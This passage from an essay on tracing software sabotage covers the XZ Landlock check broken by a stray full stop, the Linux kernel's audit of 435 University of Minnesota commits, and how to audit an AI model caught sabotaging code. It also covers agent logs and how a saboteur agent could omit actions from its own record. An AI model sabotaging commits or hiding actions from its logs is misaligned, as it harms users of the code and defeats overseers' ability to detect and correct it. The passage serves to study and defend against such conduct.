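Another act of sabotage could easily have passed for a typing error. On 26 February 2024, Jia Tan changed the test that determines whether XZ is built with Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. Jia Tan's commit message described the change as a fix to the test. The day after Freund's disclosure, sjw (2024) pointed out on the oss-security mailing list that the commit had also added a stray full stop to the build file. The full stop made the test fail every time, so a program built with that file silently lacked the protection.

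Collin removed the full stop the same day, with a message that called the check "sabotaged". Velvindron (2024), on the same list, ran `git blame` on the line and found Jia Tan's commit. Tracing therefore worked on a real act of sabotage, with one command, as it did for Priya. But it could not have established the motive. If a trusted contributor had added the full stop, nearly everyone would have called it a slip. Sabotage is the better explanation because of Jia Tan's other commits.

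People also became suspicious of innocent details. Some thought the time zones on certain commits were a clue, but Collin gives ordinary explanations for them. Another commit that drew suspicion carried Collin's name because he and Jia Tan had agreed that it should. People also speculated about a change that shortened the project's instructions for reporting security problems, but Collin had already asked Jia Tan to simplify similar templates and considered the change reasonable. Only someone who had taken part in those conversations could have answered these questions.

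### The Linux kernel's 435 commits

The Linux kernel's developers carried out a larger audit in 2021. The year before, researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent them deliberately flawed changes, called "hypocrite commits", under false names to study whether reviewers would notice. In April 2021, others at the university sent a new batch of poor changes, and many kernel developers assumed that the deception had resumed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's work and began reviewing everything the kernel had already accepted from it.

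The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board (2021), in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, gives the results for 435 commits:

| Result | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code had gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

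The audit found dozens of faulty commits but no successful sabotage. According to the board, developers had rejected or ignored every invalid change that the researchers sent under false names. They had accepted one planted change, but it turned out to be correct because the researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked. The board counts it among the 39 because the project removed it over the false name. A method that looks only for bugs would have missed this attempt, since the change meant to introduce a flaw actually improved the kernel.

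The figures also give a rare estimate of how much tracing would miss. Excluding the planted change, the audit found 63 faulty commits in its two main groups, and developers had already fixed 25 of them. Tracing from existing fixes could have found at most those 25, or 40%, even though most of the commits were more than a year old. The true share may be lower, since the reviewers probably missed some flaws too.

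About 15% of the commits were faulty, but the board had no comparison group. Most of the commits were attempts to fix bugs that the university's tools had found, often in code that few people use. Nobody can say whether 15% is unusual without re-reading similar changes by other contributors.

The code also did not show what the researchers had intended. One change, sent under the name "James Bond", looked like part of the deception, but the researchers said it was a real attempt at a fix, sent after the developer had set up the false name for the deception. The board found support for this elsewhere, since the function appeared in a list of bugs from another of the group's papers and somebody had earlier sent a similar change under a real name. The university stated that its researchers had acted in good faith in submitting the remaining patches.

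TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that the work took more than 80 developers and ended in 37 reverts. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued for reverting everything at once. That would have been quicker, but it would also have removed 349 correct changes, many of which repaired real bugs. Another commenter, a kernel developer, explained that the reviewers considered each proposed revert separately and dropped the revert if the original commit was valid.

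### Auditing a model with millions of commits

Suppose somebody catches a widely used model in one act of sabotage, and it has written a million commits. At 15 minutes each, reading them all would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work. The commits would be scattered over thousands of projects. Collin could explain many of Jia Tan's changes from memory, but no one person would know the background to all the model's changes, and the projects' records would not identify every change the model wrote. Perhaps only the company that runs the model could compile a reasonably complete list.

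Auditors would first have to establish who was behind the sabotage. If a user had asked for the harmful change, they should look at that user's other work. If an attacker had planted instructions, they should look at other agents that had read the same text. If the model had acted on its own, all commits by that version would be suspect, and perhaps those by related versions.

Auditors could then read the most dangerous commits first. Suppose the model sabotaged 1,000 of its million commits, and 800 of these are among the 20,000 that touch logins, encryption or software updates. Reading those 20,000 would take 5,000 hours, a little under three years of work for one person, and one commit in 25 would be sabotage. A random sample of the same size would contain only about 20 sabotaged commits. A smaller random sample would still be worth reading, because a saboteur might avoid the places where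 auditors are most likely to look.

The audit could mix in similar commits by other models and by people, without telling the auditors who wrote which. This would supply the comparison that the kernel audit lacked and protect against the kind of hindsight that made time zones look suspicious in the XZ case. Other models could do much of the first reading, although false alarms would then take up most of the human auditors' time. The auditors could also rerun the same model on doubtful tasks to see whether the flaw returned, which kernel developers could not do with a human researcher.

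### What agent logs could add

Evidence from outside the repository can have a much higher likelihood ratio than anything in the code. For example, a written plan to deceive a reviewer is rare in honest work. Suppose such a plan appears in the logs of 30% of sabotaged commits but only one in 10,000 ordinary bugs. Finding one would multiply the odds of sabotage by 3,000, raising the probability from 1% to about 97%. Finding none would lower it only from 1% to about 0.7%, because 70% of sabotaged commits would have no such plan in their logs.

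*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record an agent's inputs, its tool calls and their results, and its reasoning, including plans it rejected and how what it read influenced it. These records would help separate the causes of harm. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that without a trace of the agent's decisions, it is hard to tell afterwards whether planted instructions or an error caused the harm. For example, a log could show that an agent opened a bug report containing hidden instructions just before it removed a check.

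A log's record of what an agent did deserves more trust than the agent's explanations. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) points out that a tool log can establish what an agent submitted and what came back, while an explanation establishes only what the agent said. If a log shows that an agent ran a test, saw it fail because of the missing check and then deleted the test, the agent can't plausibly claim it never noticed the problem. A note such as "this check is redundant" is weaker evidence, because an honest agent or a saboteur could write it.

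Even a complete record of actions may not be enough to distinguish sabotage from honest work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had an expert carry out AI safety experiments honestly and then again while trying to reach a wrong conclusion. Human auditors had the files and commands, and could use AI and run their own experiments, but they did little better than chance at telling the sabotaged experiments from the honest ones. They usually failed to identify how the saboteur had distorted the result. The best AI auditors probably did better, but they also missed most of the saboteur's methods.

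Those logs recorded the expert's actions but not the expert's thinking or discussions with a coding assistant. An agent's written reasoning might therefore help a great deal, as it did in the July 2026 incident, if it reflects the agent's real reasons. The experiments also involved research decisions, such as choosing a weak training method, which often have no clearly correct answer. A missing bounds check is easier to recognise as a flaw, though not necessarily as a deliberate one.

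A saboteur may also control the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that by default an agent writes its own record, so an action it omits may leave no trace. An independent record can reveal the omission. In the paper's example, the agent's log contains three emails, but a separate gateway that all the messages passed through recorded four. Someone may also alter a log later. To expose such changes, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing a digital fingerprint of each record elsewhere when the record is created.

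The logs must also still exist when somebody traces the flaw. If vulnerabilities lasted as long as those Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, a company that deleted its logs after a year would still have them for only about 22% of the vulnerabilities that developers eventually fixed.
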